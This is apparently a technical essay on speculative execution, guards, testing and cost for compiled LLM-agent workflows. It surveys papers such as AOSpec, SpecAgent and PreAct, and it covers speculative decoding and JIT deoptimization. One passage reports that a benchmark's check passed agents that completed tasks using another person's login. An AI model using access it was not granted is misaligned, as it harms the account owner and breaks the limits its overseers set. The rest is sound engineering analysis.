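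The most cautious systems run no tools early. *Agent-Native by Design* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes Jac, a programming language for applications that use language models. While a model is choosing the next step of a workflow, Jac can predict the choice and send the first model request that step would make. It keeps the reply only if the program later reaches that step and makes an identical request, including the messages, settings and tools. A wrong prediction wastes one request but leaves nothing to undo. On three of five test applications, this reduced the median delay for such choices by 29% to 39%.

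AOSpec does run tools, but in isolated copies. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, designed it for agents that work through a computer's command line. The system copies the files, runs a guessed command in the copy, and waits for the agent's decision. Let *â* be the guessed action and *v̂* the version of the files it started from, and let *a* be the agent's actual action and *v* the current version of the real files. The system accepts the copy only if

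*â* = *a* and *v̂* = *v*.

Suppose a copy starts running a program's tests while the agent is still editing the program. The agent then asks for the same tests, so the actions match, but the files have changed, so the system discards the copy. Each version of the files has its own fingerprint, so the system can check for changes quickly and exactly.

Checking the starting state also lets AOSpec predict only the slow command it will start early, rather than every step before it, provided those steps don't change the files. In the recorded runs, the chance of predicting a whole sequence of commands correctly fell from 20.9% for one step to 1.2% for five.

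Chen and colleagues tested AOSpec by replaying recorded runs of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with nine combinations of model and agent software. Total time fell by 11.8% to 32.5%, depending on how fast the agent's model was assumed to write. These savings come partly from a second technique, in which the system guesses a command's output and the agent continues from the guess until the real output arrives. At a middle speed, early commands alone saved 7.1% and the two techniques together saved 17.0%.

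The copies contain only files, so discarding a copy doesn't reverse a command's effects elsewhere, such as a charge to a card. AOSpec therefore excludes effects it can't isolate. It also excludes inputs from outside the files, because a command that reads today's room prices could give a different result even if both conditions hold.

### Which actions may run early

Most agents act on services that nobody can copy, so the rule has to depend on the action. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) have a fast model predict the result of the current step and start the next call using that prediction. If the prediction is right, the call is already under way. They limit this to calls whose effects the system can reverse, by working in a copy, restoring a saved state, or repairing the damage afterwards, for example with a refund.

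In chess games between two language models, three predictions per move included the right one 54.7% of the time and reduced playing time by 19.5%. The fast model correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the calls the agent would need in simulated conversations with a shop's customers, and up to 46% when the task was to answer questions from Wikipedia.

There is a limit to what this basic method can save. For a long task, the expected share of time saved is

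*p*/(1 + *p*) × *α*/(*α* + *β*),

where *p* is the chance that at least one prediction is right, and *α* and *β* are the rates at which the fast model and the real call finish. Even with perfect, instant predictions, the saving is only a half, because the method makes no new prediction during a step that it started early, so at most every second call overlaps with another. With the accuracy measured in chess, the limit is about 35%.

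Ye and colleagues also tried a looser rule for a setting that controls how Linux shares a processor between programs. A fast model changed the setting every second without waiting for approval, and a slower model overwrote it every 10 to 15 seconds. The pair found the best value in about 13 seconds, while the slow model alone took about 200 seconds. A mistake here causes a moment of poor performance before the next value completely replaces it. A mistaken payment would remain, because a second charge doesn't replace the first.

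The rule also has to be implemented in the code. Wang and colleagues adapted the software released with *Speculative Actions* to airline and shop customer service, and found that its early calls ran in the live environment with no filter limiting them to reading. The software also added the results to the conversation without checking the predicted customer message against the real one. The strong model making the decisions succeeded on 86.0% of the airline tasks and 88.6% of the shop tasks by itself, but on 72.0% and 48.5% with the software. Wang and colleagues think the unchecked calls explain part of the drop but didn't investigate further. The paper's design includes the missing checks, so the result applies only to the released software.

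*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores a user's earlier tool calls and offers a similar one as a draft of the next. Developers use the tool descriptions to mark which tools are safe to run early. For any other tool, the system may still draft the call, but it waits for the main model to confirm the draft before running it.

An alternative rule is to run a draft early whenever it closely resembles the new request. Song and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation with 400 tool calls per run, about 45% of them to tools with irreversible effects.

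| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions per run |
|---|---|
| Run every draft early | 124 |
| Run drafts for unsafe tools early only if the similarity exceeds 0.7 | 40 |
| Never run drafts for unsafe tools early | 0 |

The zero follows from the rule, so the useful result is how many correct calls the rule delayed. About 41 per run had to wait for confirmation, while about 214 calls to safe tools still ran early. Waiting doesn't affect the system's main benefit, which is that drafts let the model write its tool calls up to 1.74 times faster.

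A higher similarity threshold would not have solved the problem, because yesterday's transfer to one person looks almost exactly like today's transfer to another. On requests from a real benchmark, some wrong drafts had a similarity of 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of the wrong drafts. Correct labels do solve the problem, but if a developer marks a payment tool as safe by mistake, nothing in SPECMEM corrects it.

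Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, separates what is permissible from what is worthwhile. A step may run early only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no side effects.
- It is idempotent in a specific sense: if the guess is wrong, running the corrected step leaves the same final state as if the wrong one had never run.
- The system can hold back its effect until it has checked the guess, as with an unsent draft of an email.

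Only then does the method ask whether an early start is likely to pay. It starts the step if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* ≥ *kC*,

where *p* is the chance that the guess is right, *V* the value in dollars of the time saved, *C* the cost of the wasted model call, and *k* a number from 0 to 1 that the operator raises to be more careful with money. The left side has the same form as WebKit's calculation for compilers, and it relies on a similar condition: a failure must waste nothing except computation. No term covers an email to the wrong person, which is why Fareed excludes such steps before using the formula. Fareed checked the formulas with synthetic numbers, so there is no evidence yet of how well the method works on real tasks.

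These rules conflict over the hotel payment. Ye and colleagues accept a refund as a repair, and Song and colleagues let developers mark a tool as safe if they can compensate for its effects. Fareed forbids charging a card early. Fareed's rule seems the better default, because a refund may take days, and in the meantime the missing $180 can cause another payment to fail.

The apparent conflict over idempotent actions is mostly about what "idempotent" means. Song and colleagues object that deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. Fareed's condition already excludes that case, because deleting the right file afterwards doesn't bring the wrong one back. The condition does allow the system to write a wrong value into a record and then replace it, which is harmless only if nobody acts on the record in between.

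### The last useful check

SpecAgent uses the difference between reversible and irreversible actions to decide where to check the small model's work. The small model looks things up freely, and the system stops it before the first action that would change something. The large model then reviews that action and the lookups just before it. It accepts as many of these steps as it finds valid, even if it would have chosen different ones, and if it accepts them all, the held action runs. If the small model makes six lookups in a row (eight in the business workflows), the system accepts them without review.

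Wang and colleagues tested this with a model of 4 billion parameters and one of 397 billion.

| Tasks | Small model alone | SpecAgent | Large model alone | SpecAgent's time, compared with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% |
| Shop customer service | 80.4% | 87.7% | 88.6% | 54% |
| Business workflows | 6.8% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 57% |
| Food delivery | 34.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 69% |

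Another test used real online tools and three large models. SpecAgent closed 53% to 75% of the gap between the small model and the large ones, but saved little or no time, because the small model ran on a single consumer graphics card.

In the most informative test for guard placement, Wang and colleagues also had the large model review every group of lookups, or every reply to the customer, on the shop tasks. Each change more than tripled calls to the large model, made runs 2.5 to 3 times as long, and lowered the success rate. Extra reviews give a fallible reviewer more chances to reject good work, and a wrong lookup does little harm if the system can delete it from the history. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier checks waste effort on steps the system could still undo, while later ones come too late.

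Reviewing an action at the right point doesn't guarantee the right decision. On the business workflows, SpecAgent recovered less than half of the difference between the two models, even though the large model reviewed every action that would change something. The rule also depends on what counts as a change. In the customer-service tests, SpecAgent holds transfers to a human agent and changes to the database for review, but not ordinary replies. Nobody can unsend a reply, though, and one that promises a refund may commit a real business to paying it.

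The hotel script breaks the rule because its guard comes after the charge. A better version does all the reversible work first:

```
1   room = find_room(hotel, dates)
2   fill in the booking form without submitting it
3   guard: the form is complete, the room is free, the price is $180
4   payment = charge(card, 180)
5   book(room, payment)
```

The unexpected question about arrival time now stops the script before any money moves, so the agent can safely answer it or start again. The guard in line 3 has to cover everything that the charge and line 5 depend on. A check on the room after line 4 could prompt a refund, but it could not prevent the charge.

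Somebody else could still take the room between lines 3 and 5. No guard can prevent this, because the world may change just after the check, but the developer can prevent it by changing the actions. Some hotels will hold a room for a few minutes, and many payment services can reserve an amount on a card and collect it only after the booking succeeds. Both let the system back out of a step that would otherwise be irreversible. If neither is available but the hotel allows free cancellation, the script should book first and charge second, so that if it fails between the two, the system can cancel the booking and has no payment to recover.

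## Testing specialized behavior against a reference

Even with its guard in the right place, the hotel script needs testing against a reference to establish that it books the right room when every check passes. For a compiler, the reference is the general code. Language models have a close equivalent in speculative decoding, where a large model checks every word that a small model proposes.

### An exact check on a small model's draft

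A language model needs a full run to generate each token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model scores them all in one run. That run takes about as long as generating a single token, because most of the time goes into reading the model's parameters from memory.

Let *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be the probabilities that the large and small models, respectively, give to a token *x*. The system accepts a drafted token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). If it rejects the token, it discards all the tokens drafted after that one and draws a replacement for the rejected token from the positive part of *p* − *q*, rescaled to sum to 1.

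Suppose the next word must be "earlier" or "later", with *p* = (0.6, 0.4) and *q* = (0.8, 0.2).

| | "earlier" | "later" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model drafts the word | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| System accepts it if drafted | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 | 1 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Written as a replacement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The system rejects a draft with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Since *p* − *q* is positive only for "later", the replacement is always "later", and each word's total probability equals *p*. This is true for any two models, because accepted drafts contribute min(*p*, *q*) to a word's probability and replacements contribute the remaining *p* − min(*p*, *q*). A bad small model therefore slows the system down without changing its output probabilities, much as a false alarm in a compiler only wastes time.

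Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) borrowed the idea from processors, which start work before knowing whether the program will need it. Their paper, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, reports making a model with 11 billion parameters two to three times faster. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) developed the method independently, and their *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* reports a similar gain on a model with 70 billion parameters. The guarantee covers the probabilities of outputs, up to rounding. Chen and colleagues did not expect identical texts, because running the model with and without speculative decoding uses random numbers differently. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes speculative decoding as now standard in production software for serving models.

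Some variants give up exactness for speed. Leviathan and colleagues suggested multiplying *q* by a number *l* below 1 before the comparison. With *l* = 0.5, the system in the example accepts every draft, so it writes "earlier" 80% of the time and the large model has no influence. The method still guarantees that no token becomes more than 1/*l* times as likely as it would be under the large model.

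Wang and colleagues compared five relaxed rules with the exact one across twelve pairs of models and six sets of tasks. At their loosest settings, the relaxed rules accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per run of the large model, but the outputs became 1.54 times as long on average. The median increase was only 8%, so a minority of very long outputs raised the average. In 114 of 360 combinations, the relaxed rule needed more runs of the large model than the exact rule. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations with graded answers. *Hibana* (2026) describes a gentler rule that relaxes the check only for tokens the large model ranks highly, and reports 26% to 43% more accepted tokens with no clear loss of accuracy.

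Even in speculative decoding, people have chosen the wrong reference. Some relaxed checking rules also exclude unlikely words, which by itself can improve a model's answers. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out that earlier papers compared these rules with a large model that lacked the same exclusion, so the damage from relaxing the check hardly showed. Compared with a large model that had the exclusion, one such rule scored 0.38 percentage points lower on school mathematics and 6.67 lower on competition problems, so a test on easy requests would have missed most of the loss.

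### Why the general agent is a weaker reference

Matching the reference exactly also preserves its mistakes. If "earlier" is the right word in the example, the exact rule is wrong 40% of the time because the large model is. The relaxed rule with *l* = 0.5 departs from the reference and happens to be wrong only 20% of the time.

Speculative decoding also depends on two properties that agents lack. The large model can check a draft much faster than it can write one, and it gives an explicit probability for every possible next token. To learn what an agent would have done with an alarm request, someone has to run the agent, which takes as much work as handling the request without a script. A single run shows only one of the things the agent might have done.

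Models' answers vary even on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. For the same five models, this estimate averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

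These figures don't estimate error rates on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Repeating a question, like rerunning a compiled script, exposes only intermittent mistakes.

Agents have more steps where they can go wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an agent that passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of the same coding agent gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test cases. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

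A test that requires a script to agree with the agent can reject a good script. The alarm workflow from García-Carrasco and colleagues would have failed such a test in the one case where it was right and the agent was wrong. It is better to check whether the job got done, provided there is a way to do so without relying on the agent.

### PreAct's test before storage

PreAct, the system that turns an agent's successful run into a program with screen checks, uses such a test to decide which programs to keep. After compiling a program, it does the following:

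1. It resets the phone, computer or website to the state it was in before the task.
2. It runs the new program from the beginning.
3. It asks the benchmark's evaluator, a separate piece of software that inspects the result, whether the task is done.
4. It stores the program only if the program reached its last step without an error and the evaluator gave it a pass.

Step 4 needs both conditions. A program whose taps have no effect could still pass if the right result was left over from earlier work. A program can also finish every step without completing the task, like the contact program that tapped "Save" but created no contact.

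Li measured the effect of the test by running each set of tasks twice. The first run started with an empty store, and the second could use any programs the first had left there.

| Platform | Tasks | Repeats of the experiment | Solved with the test, first run → second run | Solved without the test, first run → second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15 | 5 | 9.8 → 11.0 (+1.2) | 11.0 → 9.6 (−1.4) |
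| Desktop | 6 | 5 | 5.0 → 5.2 (+0.2) | 5.2 → 2.8 (−2.4) |
| Web | 12 | 4 | 6.0 → 2.0 (−4.0) | 5.75 → 0 (−5.75) |

Without the test, reuse made the system worse on all three platforms. The change from first to second run was better with the test in 13 of the 14 paired repeats, and equal in the other. On Android, the changes overstate the benefit because the group without the test happened to start 1.2 tasks higher. The test could hardly have affected the first run, which began with an empty store. In the second runs alone, the advantage is 1.4 tasks on Android, rather than 2.6. The advantage is 2.4 tasks on the desktop and 2.0 on the web.

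Besides the contact program, Li lists other programs from the logs that the test kept out. They ran to the end but put a folder in the wrong place, left the browser history in the wrong state, wrote the wrong spreadsheet formula, or gave a chart the wrong properties. On the web, all 48 replays of untested programs failed. The compiled programs for these lookup tasks often depended on page content that had since changed.

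The web results also show the limits of rejecting bad programs. The storage test rejected about 83% of the web programs, and in two of the four repeats the second run solved no tasks, because the system at first had no fallback for a task without a program. Once Li added a fallback to the full agent, the system solved as many tasks on average as Muscle-Mem, an existing tool that replays recorded actions without a storage test and calls the agent when a replay fails.

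A pass is limited evidence because the test repeats the request that the program came from. A script with a fixed `- 40 minutes` would pass easily. Li acknowledges that a stored program can still fail when a later request supplies different values. In another experiment, the system tried to use programs from six desktop tasks on 30 new tasks. It solved 16.7 of them on average, compared with about 20 in a single run without stored programs. One baseline run is too few to measure the loss, but in the logs, the system sometimes picked a browser program for an email task.

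A program can also pass a single rerun by luck. Without the storage test, the program for clearing the browser history failed in two of five repeats, apparently because the browser's state differed after each reset. A program that works 60% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing three tests in a row. But each extra test takes time. The median test took 76 seconds on Android and 141 seconds on the desktop, longer than the agent originally needed to do the task (47 and 65 seconds).

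The evidence comes from only 33 tasks and 14 paired repeats, and the repeats reuse the same tasks. The larger obstacle to using the test elsewhere is that it relies on the benchmark for both the reset and the evaluator. Outside a benchmark, running a payment script twice pays the bill twice. Li suggests a trial in an isolated copy, a way to reverse the changes, or a check that only reads the final state. All three would still need a replacement for the evaluator, and an ordinary office has no software that can check whether an expense claim came out as the employee intended.

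A benchmark evaluator can also miss important faults. AppWorld's official check passed agents that had completed their tasks with another person's login. If PreAct had used that check, it could have stored a program that uses another person's login every time it runs.

### An older system that does the same job

When a trusted system already does the job, developers can use it to get the right answer for almost any test they invent. Lao and Trummer test GenDB's programs this way, using an established database engine as the reference. Reading a database doesn't change it, so they can run thousands of comparisons without resetting anything. This tests the programs much more broadly than rerunning one request would.

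The comparison can still miss a case that nobody generates, such as the fourth return flag that would break GenDB's formula for sales totals. It also misses any mistake that the two systems share. If an analyst wanted sales through August 24 but wrote a query that excludes the 24th, the old engine and the new program will agree on the wrong total because both follow the query as written.

Most agent tasks have no existing system to serve as a reference. A company that already had reliable software for handling refund requests would have had less reason to give them to an agent. Where an older system exists, its developers may have replaced it because they disliked some of its decisions, so a difference between its behavior and the agent's may be intentional.

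### Shadow runs beside the agent

The general agent can serve as a reference, though a fallible one. In a shadow run, the specialized and general systems handle the same request, but only one of them affects the user. The audits in Surplus work this way, sending some cached requests to the model anyway.

A system could make the comparison on every request. *SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions through a series of searches. While the real search is running, a faster model guesses the result, and the agent continues from the guess. When the real result arrives, a simple program compares the answers that follow from each, and the system discards the work based on the guess if they differ. When people checked 500 of these decisions, 99.6% of the guesses that the program had accepted were indeed equivalent. The method cut waiting time by up to 40%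 while accuracy stayed about the same. On one set of questions, relying on the guesses alone reduced the share of exactly right answers from 68.7% to 38.7%.

But the reference runs every time, so the method saves time but not money. In one configuration, the cost per question rose from $0.06 to $0.16. An alarm script exists mainly to avoid the agent's cost, so its developers would compare only a sample of requests. They would also have to run one of the two systems without access to the real phone. Otherwise, both could move the same alarm 40 minutes earlier, and it would go from 7:30 to 6:10 instead of 6:50.

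The developers then have to decide what counts as a difference. Comparing tool calls would flag many harmless differences, since an agent can reach the same result by several routes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents used between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs of the same question. Comparing final states is better, but final states also varied between repeat runs in *FlashScript*.

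The number of disagreements can be misleading. For example, assume that the agent handles each request correctly in 90% of runs, that its mistakes are independent, and that each request has only one possible wrong result.

| Compared with one run of the agent | Share of requests with different results |
|---|---|
| A second run of the agent | 18% |
| A script that is always right | 10% |
| A script that is wrong on one request in 20 | 14% |

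The faulty script's output differs from the agent's less often than the agent's own output differs between runs of the same request, so a rule based on that comparison would approve the script. The perfect script's output still differs from the agent's on one request in ten, and in each of those cases the agent is wrong. Someone has to review the differences and decide which output is correct.

Running the agent five times and taking the majority result would help in this example, since the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. It wouldn't help with a request that the agent consistently misreads. A script compiled from the agent's runs may well contain the same misreading, and then the script and the agent agree. Using a different model as the reference reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, Kelly and colleagues found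 that 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed on the same variant.

Small differences also take many runs to detect. According to a calculation cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting an improvement of two percentage points on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting one point takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. A few dozen shadow runs can reveal that a script is badly wrong, but they can't show that it is as reliable as the agent.

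### Specifications and human reviewers

A written specification avoids copying the agent's mistakes because it states the required result directly. For the alarm task, it might require that the chosen alarm be set to its old time plus or minus the requested amount, that every other alarm be off, and that nothing else on the phone change. A program can check all of this after each test. The proofs about compilers rely on much more complete specifications of this kind.

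Checking against the specification can't cover what its author left out. It may also require interpreting the request first. If a model misreads "later" as "earlier" and passes that reading to both the script and the checker, the result will satisfy the specification and still be wrong.

Some useful rules can be checked without knowing the right answer. "Move my alarm 40 minutes earlier" and "Make my alarm 40 minutes earlier" should produce the same time, and changing "earlier" to "later" should produce a different one. The literal alarm script breaks the second rule, which we can tell without running the agent for comparison. A script that swapped the two directions would satisfy both rules, so rules like these work best alongside a few cases with known answers.

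People can judge cases that no specification covers, and the user who made the request has the best evidence of what it meant. But people also make mistakes. Even after Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found difficult, individual volunteers answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The researchers attributed all of these errors to the volunteers rather than the questions.

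The volunteers at least made different mistakes from the models. In the larger set of questions, before that filtering, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. A human reviewer is therefore good at checking whether a program read the screen correctly, but less reliable at checking a long chain of conditions in its code.

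Reviewers also disagree about quality. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment in which 28 people graded programming work using the same written criteria. Their agreement with one another was close to zero, and they were inconsistent when they regraded the same work. Reviewers should agree much more about whether the alarm is set for 6:50 than about whether a script is "good".

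Reviewers can cover more requests if they examine only those where the script and the agent disagree in shadow runs. With the faulty script in the table, they would examine 14 of every 100 requests and see, on average, 4.5 of the script's 5 mistakes. That calculation assumes the script and the agent make mistakes independently. If the script's mistakes came from the agent, the two would often agree on the wrong result, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of the requests where the script and the agent agree.

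## When to discard, rebuild or avoid specialized behavior

Failed guards or shadow runs may show that a script no longer suits the requests it gets. Its operator can then rebuild it, or withdraw it and let the agent do the work. Compilers make this choice automatically, and their bug trackers contain many cases where they chose badly.

### Failing, recompiling and failing again

When `total` receives a string, the engine records the string and can recompile the function with general addition. The new code is slower, but a string can't make it fail. If every failure leads to a weaker assumption, the compiled code eventually contains no assumptions that can fail.

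In a deoptimization cycle, the new assumption is just as narrow as the old one. GraalVM's *Deoptimization Cycle Patterns*, a guide for people who build programming languages on that platform, gives the example of a function that assumes its argument will be the same as last time. In simplified form:

```
guard: arg == cached    else set cached = arg and discard this code
return cached
```

If the argument is 7, then 8, then 9, the engine can keep discarding the specialized code and recompiling it for the latest value. The remedy is to cache one value and switch permanently to code that accepts any integer as soon as a different value appears. A version that switches only after 20 changes also stops recompiling eventually, but the engine may compile and discard the code up to 20 times first. GraalVM's cycle detector, which by default starts after 15 compilations, may report this as a cycle.

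Some cycles are harder to spot. Suppose the compiled code assumes that a setup step has already happened, but every new session starts without it. Each session fails the guard only once, but the failures continue as long as new sessions start. GraalVM's suggested fix is to do the setup in advance, or to do it when needed without discarding the compiled code.

*Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* covers 191 performance bugs in two Java and two JavaScript compilers, 55 of them caused by speculation. Speculation caused 45% of the bugs in the JavaScript compilers and 15% in the Java ones, probably because a JavaScript compiler has to guess much more. Some of the speculation bugs were cycles of repeated recompilation, while others were errors in recording what a program has done. In one cycle, HotSpot kept recompiling a method under the same wrong assumption about an object's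 type until it reached its recompilation limit.

Another HotSpot bug involved a loop that squared every integer below 5 million, using a Java method that throws an exception if the result exceeds 32 bits. The result is too large for every integer from 46,341 up. HotSpot nevertheless kept the code that assumed no overflow, so nearly every call ended in deoptimization.

Guards may keep failing after a compiler reaches its recompilation limit. According to a bug report from OpenJDK, the project that develops HotSpot, the engine stops replacing the code after too many recompilations and leaves the failing guard in place. If the program then reaches that guard often, it may deoptimize thousands of times per second. An older OpenJDK report described this response as dangerous and recommended that HotSpot stop compiling the method.

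A compiler can also give up on a method too early. OpenJDK's *PerMethodTrapLimit and PerBytecodeRecompilationCutoff should be different values* describes many threads hitting the same guard at about the same time. Together they can push the count over the limit and bar the method from compilation, even though a single recompilation would have solved the problem.

Operators of agent workflows can learn from all of these. If the alarm script accepts only "40 minutes" and somebody asks for 20, rebuilding it with a fixed 20 would start a cycle of rebuilds, so the new version should read the amount from the request. The step types in the workflows from García-Carrasco and colleagues offer other ways to weaken an assumption. If code that extracts a year from a sentence fails on new wording, a model can choose the year from a list or, if that fails, extract it without one. These versions cost more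 per run but depend less on the wording.

If even the most general version keeps failing, requests should go straight to the agent. A system that stops rebuilding but still tries the old workflow first wastes work on a failed attempt every time, much like HotSpot with its leftover guard.

It also matters whether the operator counts failures or causes. If an app update breaks a workflow and fifty users run into the problem within a minute, those fifty failures have one cause, and one rebuild may fix it. If every new user sees a consent screen on the first run, rebuilding won't help, and the agent should deal with the screen without changing the workflow.

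### Listing what a workflow depends on

A guard detects a change only when the program runs the guard. For facts that rarely change, compilers instead keep a list of the code that depends on them. According to OpenJDK's documentation, HotSpot's compilation log contains a "dependency" entry for each assumption about the program's classes, for example, that a method has only one implementation.

An agent's workflow could have such a list too. For example, a workflow might read a customer's purchase from a web page, use a model to classify the complaint, apply the company's refund policy and pay the refund.

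| The workflow depends on | Does a change send a signal? | What to record or check |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the payment tool | Often, if the provider publishes version numbers | The version and a fingerprint of the tool's description |
| Text of the refund policy | Yes, if everyone uses one official copy | A fingerprint of the text |
| Permission to pay refunds | Usually, when the permission system records the change | The current permission, before every payment |
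| Layout of the purchase page | Rarely | The fields the workflow reads, on every run |
| Version of the model | Yes with a fixed version name, but not if the provider updates the model behind a general name | The exact version, and results on a few known cases |

When a listed fact changes, the system should withdraw every workflow that depends on it. A new model version might affect a hundred workflows and leave most of them working, so instead of deleting them all, the operator can suspend them, test them again and restore those that pass. A run already under way should stop before its next irreversible action.

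The trace is a good place to start the list, since it shows every tool the agent called. Every lookup the compiler removed is especially important to include. If the agent read the refund policy and the workflow doesn't, the workflow depends on the policy staying the same.

The hardest changes to catch are those that come without notice and cause no visible error. A redesigned page that moves a button may stop the workflow with an error, but if the page keeps its "Total" field and starts including shipping in it, the workflow will refund the wrong amount. Kabadzhov, Marinelli and Appuswamy (2026), in *From Custom-Fit to Portable*, measured how often changes go unnoticed in one setting. They had a model write separate graphics processor (GPU) programs for 13 database queries, then ran them unmodified on ten times as much data. Two gave correct answers, five crashed, and six returned wrong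 answers without an error. Checking the size of the data would have prevented all eleven failures, but would also have raised two false alarms.

When no signal exists, the operator can set an expiry date for the workflow or keep comparing a sample of its runs with the agent's. Both methods limit how long a silent error lasts, as they would for outdated cached answers, but neither prevents the first error.

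### Correcting entries while they are in use

Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026), in *AgenticCache*, have a language model check stored behavior while the agent acts on it. Their agents are simulated robots that carry objects, cook or assemble puzzles. Each robot has a small cache of which plan tends to follow which, such as carrying an object after grasping it. An entry also stores the range of conditions in which that step has occurred, for example how many objects the robot was holding. The cache skips entries whose ranges exclude the current state, and picks the one with the highest score among the rest:

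score = (times this plan has followed the previous one) × (share of its appearances as a candidate that the model confirmed)

The robot starts on the chosen plan immediately. Meanwhile, the model chooses a plan from a slightly earlier state. If the robot has already followed the model's choice, the system raises the entry's count. Otherwise, it lowers the mistaken entry's count, adds or strengthens the entry for the model's choice, and switches the robot to that plan if still possible. If no entry fits, the robot waits for the model.

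On the object-carrying task, a fixed cache succeeded 24% of the time and the full system 70.7%. Switching plans, which helps the current run, contributed about 35 percentage points of that gain, and updating the cache entries, which helps later runs, contributed about 12.

The model keeps running in the background, so the savings are modest compared with a compiled workflow. Across four benchmarks and three OpenAI models from 2025, the system used 50% fewer tokens and 65% less time on average than robots that waited for the model at every step. The corrections can also be wrong. By the end of one test, the cache maintained by GPT-5 chose what GPT-5 would have chosen about 76% of the time, compared with about 66% for the cache maintained by the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

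Even a correct intervention may come late. Kim and colleagues describe two robots that both claim the same cutting board and block each other for several steps before the model intervenes. A robot can usually back away from a cutting board, but a workflow should not be allowed to send payments if mistakes may be corrected only afterward.

Each PreAct program has a signature that identifies its kind of task. When a new program passes the storage test, it replaces the entire old program with the same signature. This removes outdated assumptions but may also remove useful ones. Suppose the contacts app asks which account to use on some days and not on others. A program that handles the question could replace one that doesn't, fail the next day, and be due for replacement again. Li expects programs to gain branches for such cases, but the published procedure only replaces whole programs and doesn't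 limit how often.

On the web benchmark, the storage test rejected most programs, so PreAct depended on its fallback to the agent. For the fallback to work, Li also had to delete programs that the agent created while recovering from a failed storage test, because a single leftover program could keep the system from calling the agent. The fallback restored accuracy, but repeat runs used about 65,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 on first runs. Changing the model that writes the programs didn't help, since the test rejected 89% of the new model's programs. A system that counted rejections would soon stop compiling programs for tasks like these.

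### When a workflow pays for itself

Let *C* be the cost of building a workflow, *a* the cost of an agent run and *r* the cost of a workflow run. After *n* requests, the agent alone has cost *na*, and the workflow has cost *C* + *nr*. The two are equal when

*n* = *C*/(*a* − *r*).

García-Carrasco and colleagues include both the recorded runs and the compilation in *C*. But if the agent handled those requests for real users, the runs were necessary anyway and only the compilation is extra. The last column of the table therefore excludes the recorded runs.

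| Task | *C* | *a* | *r* | Break-even | Break-even, counting only the compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following artists | $0.110 | $0.002247 | $0.000023 | 50 runs | 32 runs |
| Moving alarms | $0.063 | $0.001573 | $0.000034 | 41 runs | 27 runs |
| Deleting songs | $0.126 | $0.004111 | $0 | 31 runs | 13 runs |

Making the workflow itself cheaper would hardly change these numbers, because *r* is already tiny compared with *a*.

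Now suppose that a guard fails on a share *f* of requests. Let *g* be the cost of the guards per request and *d* the extra cost of handing a failed run to the agent. If every request pays for the guards and the workflow, and the failed ones also pay for the agent and the handover, the average cost is

*g* + *r* + *f*(*a* + *d*).

Subtracting this from *a* gives the average saving, so

*n* = *C*/((1 − *f*)*a* − *r* − *g* − *fd*).

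For the artist workflow, with *f* = 0.2 and *g* = *d* = 0, the break-even count rises from 50 to 62. If sorting out each failed run costs as much as another agent run (*d* = *a*), the count rises to about 83, and the workflow never breaks even once nearly half the requests fail.

These runs have to happen before something forces a rebuild. A weekly request would take about 14 months to reach 62 runs, and few websites stay the same for that long.

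The same arithmetic can show whether a rebuild is worthwhile. Suppose a more general artist workflow would eliminate all the failures and cost $0.000132 per run, the workflows' average when a large model answered their questions. It would save $0.00045 per request in agent runs and add $0.00011 in model calls. If compiling it costs $0.070, it pays for itself after about 206 requests. For fewer requests than that, it is cheaper to let the agent handle every fifth case.

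So far, the formula omits the harm done by false passes. Let *q* be the share of requests that the workflow gets wrong unnoticed, beyond those the agent would have gotten wrong, and *H* the average harm in dollars:

*n* = *C*/((1 − *f*)*a* − *r* − *g* − *fd* − *qH*).

In the example with *f* = 0.2, the saving before subtracting harm is $0.00177 per request. If each mistake causes $10 of harm, as in the alarm example, one extra mistake in about 5,600 requests cancels the saving. If each mistake causes one cent of harm, the workflow can make extra mistakes on almost 18% of requests before it loses money.

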